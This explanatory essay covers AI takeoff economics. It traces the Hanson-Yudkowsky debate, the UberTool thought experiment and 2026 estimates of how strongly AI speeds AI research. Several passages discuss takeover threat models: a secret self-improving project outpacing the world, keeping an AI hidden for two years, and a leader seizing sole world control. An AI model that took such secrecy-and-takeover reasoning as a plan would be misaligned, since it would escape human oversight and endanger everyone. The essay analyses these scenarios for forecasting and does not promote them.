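# How quickly technological advances enable further advances, and whether competing firms survive

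## The question and where it was first posed

New technology often helps to produce newer technology. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, so faster chips speed up the design of the next ones. How quickly one advance leads to another, and how much of the benefit stays with the firm that made it, affect how many firms can keep competing when progress is fast. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about this since November 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posed the question in a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool. He posted it on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared at the time with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the two debated it there for about a month. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving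 itself very quickly.

### The UberTool company

Hanson started from the fact that toolmakers use tools. In his vocabulary, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Chip-design software aids chips, and chips aid the software, which runs faster on better chips. Tools can also form a longer cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. An improvement to any tool in the cycle eventually makes that same tool easier to improve again. If the cycle is short and the aid at each step is strong, the whole set of tools may improve very quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

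UberTool Corp believes it has found a set of tools that could set off such a storm, and it asks a venture capitalist for the millions it needs to start. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements and focuses on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. Those developers use each set of better tools to build the next set faster. The company plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. It would then burst out and, in Hanson's phrase, basically "take over the world."

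This is an odd business plan, because UberTool has almost nothing to sell for most of its life. An ordinary toolmaker sells each new model. Its customers, some of them competitors, get much of the benefit, and the revenue funds the next model. UberTool gives up that revenue to keep its tools secret, so its internal gains have to outpace everything the open economy achieves by trading tools. Hanson noted that the prize was so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, and he asked what would convince a reader that UberTool had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to be in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and added that farming set the bar too low.

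### Engelbart's team as a test case

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and who, as far as Hanson knew, had come closest to acting on such a plan. In his 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His aim was "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015), by which he meant a whole way of working rather than a few clever tricks. He then led a skilled team that worked on this plan for many years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web is built on.

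Engelbart's project seemed like the best opportunity for tools that improve tools to carry a small group past everybody else. Hanson considered the computer the most powerful invention of its century, and thought computer tools were unusually able to improve one another. Engelbart understood this years before most people did, and foresaw in detail what the tools would look like. He never proposed to take over anything, but Hanson wanted to know how far ahead such a team could get. Engelbart's team did not get very far ahead. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making better tools.

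Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. A closed team cuts itself off from that community. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software. He granted that small teams had at times suddenly gained outsized power, but he could not recall a case in which it came from tools that rapidly improved one another. He asked why anyone should expect otherwise of a small team of AIs, or of a single AI.

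A single case is weak evidence here. Engelbart demonstrated his work in public instead of hiding it, and his money ran out, so he never ran the experiment that UberTool proposes. Still, his story is some evidence against the assumption that whoever has the right big ideas first will get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky agreed that an Engelbart who had tried the UberTool route would have failed, but he thought the reason was that the feedback loop was too weak. He had already proposed the term "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes, in some sense, one of its own inputs or a change in its own structure. He thought high recursivity, combined with earlier gains making later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse helps a programmer a little, but it cannot design a better mouse, so people still have to do most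 of the work in every round of improvement.

Yudkowsky made the point with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose someone runs it on its own source code and the new version gets 20% more done in the same time. The new version can use the extra time to look for further speedups, but these bring the total gain only to 24%. The next round brings it to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%, because each round adds a fifth of what the previous one did. Yudkowsky called this ratio *k*, a symbol from the physics of nuclear chain reactions, where it is the number of further fissions that one fission causes. The gains shrink from round to round if *k* is below one and grow if it is above one. *k* is roughly similar to what this field measures as feedback strength, the percentage by which the rate of new advances rises when the existing stock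 of advances grows by one percent and other inputs stay fixed.

Several things kept *k* low in Engelbart's case. Much of the work of writing or inventing is thinking, which a better screen does not speed up. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would have been only 2%. A small team also takes most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1% of the advances it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity raises its overall pace by 0.5%, which could easily go unnoticed. The outside world may also have a thousand times as many people working, and a team cannot outpace them with a 50% boost that leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Yudkowsky wrote that such a company can either give its own people a 10% boost or sell the product and give many people a 10% boost, and that it may as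 well sell if it has no realistic hope of outcompeting the rest of the world.

Hanson questioned the small percentages, asking whether an office worker with a modern computer was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that general office productivity was irrelevant, since only the part of an improvement that goes into still better tools can compound. The distinction is fair, but neither man had a measurement of it. Yudkowsky chose all these figures as illustrations, and the exchange did not settle how weak Engelbart's loop was.

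Feeding a system's output back in as input is not enough to sustain improvement. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than human beings or natural selection. Yet its improvements to itself did not lead to enough new ones, and its progress stalled even though Lenat pruned its rules by hand.

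### One project or the whole economy

A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the UberTool had already arrived, though Engelbart was not the one who built it. The reader argued that nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without existing high-end chips, and that the internet, Google and the rest of the computing industry together did what Engelbart had hoped his tools would do. Yudkowsky did not deny that humanity as a whole was growing extraordinarily fast compared with the rest of the biosphere, but he wanted to know whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could grow that fast compared with human society.

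The two were discussing different kinds of takeoff. In a local takeoff, one project's capability grows rapidly and leaves the rest of the world behind. In a global takeoff, growth spreads across the whole economy, and most participants speed up together. Computing has so far followed the global pattern. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people constantly used computers to improve computers, yet no individual, group or country turned an early advantage into a lasting one and took over the world.

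Economists have studied the global kind as general-purpose technologies, which much of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. This definition follows *General-Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995), whose examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Their working paper, *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), uses the electric motor to explain how such a technology prompts further inventions. In American manufacturing, electric motors supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group the machines near the engine. With small electric motors, they redesigned their factories to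 put each machine where the work required it.

Better motors make it more profitable to redesign factories, which in turn makes it more profitable to improve motors. This is Hanson's aid cycle with its links in different firms. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed in a formal model that when those firms deal with each other only at arm's length, both sides innovate "too little, too late", because neither can collect the full value its inventions create for the other. For UberTool, this means that strong feedback does not by itself produce a single winner, since advances can reinforce one another across an economy while the benefit spreads to many firms. But a company that owned both sides of the cycle would collect the value that separate firms cannot, which gives closed development a real economic advantage to weigh against its isolation.

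Yudkowsky thought AI would be the case where the closed side won. His main reason was that AI researchers of the time shared raw data but hardly any of what their programs had learned. Each new program had its own design and did its own learning, and it was far easier to alter a program's own code than to sell the alteration for use in a program written differently. Hanson expected the gains to spread. He gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be more than 10%.

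### The argument in four claims

The argument that fast progress leaves only one or a few firms standing comes to this:

1. Each advance brings the next one much sooner.
2. The gains stay with the firm that made them.
3. The leader's capability gap, meaning how far ahead it is at a given moment as a ratio of capability, therefore becomes large.
4. A large gap removes rivals, who stop existing as independent competitors.

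Yudkowsky illustrated how the steps connect with self-replicating nanotechnology, microscopic factories that build copies of themselves from atoms. One factory makes two, two make four, and so on, which is a simple form of feedback. Because the factories could make their own parts and solar cells, their owner might need no suppliers and so keep the growth to itself. Suppose a hundred groups are working on the technology and one succeeds a week before the rest. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some such machines could spread through the Earth in two days. A one-week lead, which would matter little in an ordinary industry, would then be enormous. The speed of the machines does not determine what the winner would do to the other ninety-nine groups.

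This route requires all four claims to be true. Without the feedback, the leader is in the position of Engelbart's team, with a private advantage that stays small because most of its progress comes from outside. If feedback is fast but gains leak to competitors, the result is a global takeoff, in which the first firm to find an improvement soon sees it in its competitors' products. Even with fast feedback and secrecy, the gap may not last. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to rush to somewhere near the limits of its hardware. If a rival with similar hardware reached the same limits a few weeks later, the gap would close, and the outcome would depend on what the leader did in the meantime. Even if the gap lasted, a firm far behind the leader might survive by selling something cheaper or more specialised.

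The probabilities of the four claims therefore multiply. A forecaster who gives each claim a 70% probability, assuming the ones before it hold, gives the whole route about 24%. Yudkowsky would have objected to dividing the claim about feedback in the same way. He offered five sources of sudden gains: discoveries that lead to others, cycles of reinvestment, single insights that make a hard problem easy, an AI's ability to redesign its own thinking, and surprises that nobody less intelligent could foresee. Growth could jump without all five being real, so doubts about one do little to weaken the rest. The other three claims did not have this range of support in the debate.

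Whether an advance is fast enough depends more on how others react than on how many months or years it takes. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. Similarly, a few months of rapid progress matter in competition between firms if rivals need years to catch up, but hardly matter if they need weeks.

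An industry can also end up with few firms when progress is slow. High fixed costs are the simplest cause. Suppose every competitor has to spend $3 billion a year on development whatever its sales, and the whole market yields $10 billion a year after running costs. The market can then support only three such firms, even if the technology barely changes from one decade to the next. Hanson's list of factors that spread competitors apart includes unequal resources, earlier wins that make later wins easier, and users who prefer the product that others already use, none of which requires rapid advances. An industry with two surviving firms is therefore weak evidence by itself that its advances sped up further advances.

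### Who disputes which claim

Later retellings have tended to treat the dispute as one about speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change over decades or centuries, with each technology a jumping-off point for others, and Yudkowsky as expecting one that takes between a few hours and a few years. That fits Yudkowsky better than Hanson, who suggested in 2008, from the record of earlier growth transitions, that the next one would take a few years at most and that the world economy would afterwards double in size every week to month. Hanson instead disputed the claim that the gains would stay with one project. He thought success had spread comparatively evenly after the inventions of farming and industry mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, and he expected that to continue.

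The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took up the gradual side of the debate in 2018, also accepts that AI which develops better AI would lead to runaway growth, but he disputes the idea of a sudden gap. He argues that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, so the leader's rivals should already have something nearly as good. He expects world output to double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within one year, though he gives a faster course about a one-in-three chance. In the gradual case, according to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary political and economic competition would shape the outcome more than any single actor would, except the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest corporations, so even a gradual takeoff could have few participants.

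Economists also disagree about whether the feedback will be strong. In a later debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant gave a 65% chance that growth would become explosive, meaning far above the past century's rate for at least a decade, once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. His opponent thought growth would very likely pick up but put the chance of an explosion at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the low end of the definition. Both estimates concern the world economy, so a reader could accept the higher one and still expect many competing firms to survive.

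The claim that a large gap removes rivals got the least attention in 2008. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, raised it in an exchange about emulations, software copies of human brains that could work as employees. He argued that a leading power would be tempted to seize its early advantage and prevent competition altogether, something economics had ruled out in the past. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would establish sole control of the world. Hanson replied that the means of control under discussion, such as repossessing an emulation's body or checking its work history, were not remotely sufficient for a world regime, and that Shulman would have to convince people of whatever detailed model he had in mind. Shulman said he did have one, but would need a number of posts to discuss it thoroughly.

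## How strongly one advance helps produce the next

Whether each advance brings the next one much sooner depends on feedback strength, which Yudkowsky's *k* roughly represented. Feedback strength is an elasticity, a kind of measure used by economists who study research. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

### Three regimes

Let *A* stand for the stock of advances. In AI research this usually means the efficiency of algorithms, which economists measure by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same model takes a third of the computing power. Feedback strength, or *E*, is the elasticity of the rate of new advances with respect to *A* while staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. If *E* is constant, then

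new advances per month = *c* × *A*ᴱ

where *c* is a fixed number that depends on the outside inputs. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᴱ⁻¹

If *E* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and *A* doubles at regular intervals. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* grows, so progress speeds up without any increase in staff or computing power (self-sustaining acceleration). If *E* is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

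The formula also gives the timing, since each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᴱ times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Feedback strength | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | about 242 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | about 70 months |

Ten doublings multiply the stock about a thousandfold, and the slowest case takes more than three times as long as the fastest to complete them. The first two doublings, however, take 25.8, 24 and 22.4 months in the three cases, and ordinary measurement error could hide differences that small.

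At a feedback strength of 1.2, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so a feedback strength above one must eventually fall. The practical question is how far capabilities advance before it does.

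Progress can be rapid even when feedback is weak, if outside inputs keep growing. Suppose a field doubles its research effort every two years by hiring, and each doubling of effort doubles efficiency. Efficiency then doubles every two years for as long as hiring continues at that pace. One therefore can't infer much about the strength of feedback from a smooth exponential trend without also knowing how fast the inputs grew. Most attempts to estimate feedback in AI start from the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

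### The loop through AI itself

In most industries, earlier advances affect later ones directly. They give researchers something to build on, but they also use up the easiest ideas to find. In AI, earlier advances also have an indirect effect, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and those models help find better algorithms.

The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms' efficiency makes models 2% more capable on some scale, and a 1% gain in models' capability raises the rate of new advances by 0.3%. The loop then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to feedback strength. If the direct effect of earlier advances contributes another 0.3, the total is 0.9, and progress slows slightly once outside inputs stop growing.

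Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. Models might become far better at writing legal contracts without helping AI research at all, and the loop would then contribute nothing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Programs are easy to test, so AI may improve quickly at optimising them but slowly at messier work. A developer could then have a strong loop in its own research while its models add comparatively little to output in the rest of the economy.

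The loop can also run strongly for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, but making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is very likely to be better at some parts of model training than at others.

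### Why feedback might be strong or weak

The statistician I. J. Good made the original case for strong feedback in 1965. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues). His conclusion also requires an assumption he didn't state, that each generation's extra intelligence at least makes up for any increase in the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If it doesn't, progress will slow down even if machines do all the research.

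Yudkowsky's 2008 essays gave a reason to expect the extra intelligence to have the larger effect. People had improved their tools, books and institutions for centuries, but their brains had stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites itself would be improving the equivalent of its own brain. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to run away, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right size. He was right that steady growth with fixed inputs requires this balance, which in the formula is a feedback strength of exactly one. But AI developers have been adding staff and computing power. As long as they continue, progress will look smooth and rapid even if the feedback strength is well below one, and will at first seem to speed up only slightly if it passes one.

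In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind gets when it uses its own thinking to improve minds. He drew part of his evidence from the evolution of the human brain, where he saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns to larger brains. He also proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and name the historical facts that would refute it.

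The case against strong feedback, like Hanson's doubts about UberTool, relies mostly on the history of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues later quantified that history in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues, feedback strength in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has been well below one, so steady improvement has required an ever larger research effort.

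AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples, each of which can happen only once: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

AI agents also seem to reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers publicly compete to train faster. From interviews with contributors to the contest, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but gained hardly anything more after a few thousand dollars per run. Although this was only one task, and the published curve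 for the agent comes from a single run, the result suggests that a developer cannot yet turn money into better algorithms just by running more agents for longer.

Whether this history carries over to AI depends on what limited the earlier industries. Semiconductor companies also used their products to design better ones, and the feedback stayed weak. But people did nearly all of the thinking, and better chips did not supply more or better engineers. We can therefore learn more from such industries about the direct effect of earlier advances than about the feedback loop through AI.

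### A calibration for 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strongly advances in AI help produce further advances. They broke this feedback loop into three factors. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is above one.

1. **The return to research.** They took the efficiency of algorithms to be tripling every year, and research staff and experimental computing power to be growing about as fast. One doubling of effort has therefore gone with about one doubling of efficiency, which makes this factor 1.
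2. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale. More computing power raises a model's score at a known rate. If better algorithms act like extra computing power, this factor is about 6.5, which means that one more point on the index takes algorithms roughly 15% more efficient.
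3. **The gain in research from more capable models.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point. They had almost no direct evidence for it, so they asked how large it would have to be.

The loop can produce the next point only if the last point raised research productivity by at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. This is because one more point takes about 15% better algorithms, which at a return of one take about 15% more research effort. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

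For comparison, they roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, published in the system card (safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

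With 9% in place of 15%, the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. This is the strength of the loop relative to the strength it would need to reach the threshold. The product and the feedback strength, *E*, pass one at the same moment but can differ below it. A product of 0.6 means a feedback strength of 0.6 if earlier advances have no direct effect, and 0.8 if their direct effect is 0.5, as in the slowest row of the table. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

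The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It is the opinion of a developer's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would lower the product to about 0.3. Research also depends on experiments, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for them to finish, so total research effort grows by less than fourfold. The staff survey also appeared with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8, so the productivity and capability gains come from different models.

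But the recent gain per point may be higher than the average over all 16 points, because the earliest coding agents probably contributed much less than the latest. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

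The return to research is just as uncertain. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole process of building models range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If the gain is tenfold, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the rough estimate of 9% would already exceed it. But if research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, though outsiders do not know the starting share.

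The factor of 6.5 assumes that an improvement in algorithms is as good as an equal increase in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured progress depends on scale. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Tadepalli notes that only about a 2.6-fold gain remains after removing the changes that work better in larger models. If this dependence on scale is unavoidable, better algorithms will do little for a developer whose computing power has stopped growing. But it may instead reflect what researchers chose to look for, since they expected computing power to keep growing and had little reason to search for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount.

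The calibration shows that the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers is not enough by itself to establish that feedback is above one. Its inputs are too poor to show that feedback is below one.

### If AI did all the research

The calibration describes a period in which AI helped human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) starts from a later point, when AI can do all of the research. Efficiency then matters more, because doubling the software's efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The condition then depends only on the return to research. If doubling research effort more than doubles the quality of software, the extra researchers are more than enough to produce the next doubling. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*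 explains that above this threshold, automated research could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

Eth and Davidson found that software had probably improved faster in recent years than the number of human researchers had grown. Tadepalli gives their range for the return as 1 to 4. On that evidence, fully automating AI development would cause self-sustaining acceleration even with a fixed stock of chips, and the first systems able to do it might produce much better ones within months.

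Other estimates are less clear. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at several areas of AI and found ranges that extend from below one to above one. Their central estimates, as Tadepalli lists them, are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Erdil and colleagues, in a separate study, estimated a return of 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of both research input and output are very imperfect. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the published figures are not independent.

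All of these figures rest on the assumption that more thinking can always speed up research. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how each company's ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

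Whitfill and Wu's result depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments of any size are useful, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is about 2.6. A value above one means that each can easily replace the other, so many AI researchers could keep progress going with a fixed supply of chips. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, the estimate is about zero. Each experiment then needs more computing power as models grow, and extra researchers add almost nothing unless the number of experiments also grows. In that case, progress could accelerate only if earlier advances made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have started the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

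The data are not good enough to show which of the two cases is correct. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing was from OpenAI in 2024, when it equaled a third of the company's spending on training, and they applied that fraction to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently as a check, their estimate also fell from 2.6 to 0.9, slightly below the line between easy and difficult substitution.

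Forethought acknowledges the problem and replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need in the past, so the same computing power may run more and more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if experiments have to be close to the size of the newest models, because better algorithms make those models more powerful by the same proportion and experiments that match them need as much computing power as before. The dispute is therefore largely about how well researchers, or AI systems, can predict from a small test what will work in a large model. A developer could measure this directly by giving some teams more staff and others more chips.

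Tadepalli's calibration from October 2026 addresses a different shortcut. A standard model of research treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, so enough first-year students can match any leading scientist. Tadepalli replaces this assumption with two conditions, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The cost of running AI must fall fast enough for automated labour to keep growing, and AI must take over new kinds of research task fast enough that the tasks left to people do not hold up the rest.

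Tadepalli estimates the return on cost at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing annual growth in the efficiency of running AI (0.92) by annual growth in research staff (0.86), both in logarithmic units. The return on new tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence and the model omits the computing power that experiments need. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency growth. Both conditions held in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth estimates and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

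Tadepalli's 1.07 is compatible with the loop strength of 0.6 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The 0.6 is based on how much recent models have added to research so far, while 1.07 is where the trends would lead if they continued until people did only a small share of the tasks.

### A threshold for a single developer

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance inside one developer's research process. He takes the gain in research productivity that a more capable model could bring, multiplies it by the fraction that survives review, testing, integration and training to reach the next model, and divides the result by the rate at which progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if this ratio is above one, and its effect fades if the ratio is below one.

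Suppose an advance in capability could raise research productivity by 30%, but half of that gain is lost because people cannot check the AI's work fast enough. If the same advance makes further progress 20% harder, the ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. Faster checking could raise the ratio above one without any change in the model. Two developers with equally good models could therefore be on different sides of that threshold.

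In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra chips and staff do not change the ratio. They bring improvements sooner, but the developer also reaches the harder problems sooner. A developer that spends heavily may therefore advance quickly with a ratio below one, while another's progress may still look ordinary after its ratio has risen above one. Even when the ratio is above one, the delay before an improvement starts to help research limits how fast progress can accelerate. Burtsev also finds that developers who learn from one another can have a ratio above one as a group even if each developer's own ratio is below one.

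Burtsev expects a ratio above one to be temporary within any one approach to building AI, because progress gets harder as the approach nears its limits. In his simulations, a system without feedback takes 24 years to reach what he labels general intelligence and 96 years to reach what he labels superintelligence. With weak feedback, where the ratio never reaches one, these times fall to about 21 and 74 years. If the ratio goes slightly above one for a time, they fall to about 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different cases, so these times are not forecasts. But feedback can still save decades even if the ratio never reaches one, and a short period above one can leave a developer permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

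### What developers report

Developers have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, and nearly all of them are rising. Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI may write longer programs or do work that nobody would otherwise have done. The same report compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Results in system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are more mixed. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

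Favaro and Wright published Anthropic's most direct measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They divided the company's work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of the work that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and as Tadepalli points out, it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the individual tasks.

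In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in.

Even an accurate measure of the share of work that is automated would not be enough to determine how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work without using any staff time, and that staff divided the time they saved among all the remaining work. Output would rise by about 35%, far less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The two figures can be consistent, because Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead. The strength of the feedback depends on how much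 more research gets done with each further improvement in the model, which cannot be calculated from a single measurement of either the automated share or the reported gain.

Cunningham and colleagues list useful figures that developers could release without revealing how their models work. These include the computing power used for new models, how developers divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI for research. One of their easier suggestions is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

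## How long one advance takes to enable the next

Strong feedback can still be slow if there is a long feedback delay, which is the time between making an advance and using it in the work that produces the next one. Suppose two companies have equally strong feedback, with each advance leading to another one 50% larger. One company can use an advance in its own research within a month, and after two years its latest advance is about 17,000 times as large as the one it started with. The other company needs two years for each round, so its latest advance is only 1.5 times as large.

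### How the delay limits growth

When *R*, Burtsev's ratio of feedback to rising difficulty, is above one, a small extra gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev also worked out how quickly it grows. However fast research becomes, the growth rate of the gain stays below

ln(*R*) / delay

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gain multiplies by at most *R* each time it goes round the loop, and it cannot go round faster than the delay allows. If *R* is 1.5, it needs about 1.7 rounds to double. That takes about 10 months if the delay is six months, and under 2 months if the delay is one month. A developer that hires staff or buys chips gets closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher *R* changes the limit itself.

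Developers are probably still far from it. Cunningham and colleagues took research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both to be tripling every year, which suggests that progress gets roughly three times as hard each year. The middle column of this table puts that pace into Burtsev's equation, again with *R* at 1.5:

| Feedback delay | Time for a gain to double at the recent pace | Time to double when research is extremely fast |
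|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 27 months | about 10 months |
| 1 month | about 17 months | under 2 months |

Cutting the delay from six months to one shortens the doubling time by only about a third at the recent pace, but by five-sixths when research is extremely fast. The delay therefore matters most under the conditions envisioned by people who expect an intelligence explosion.

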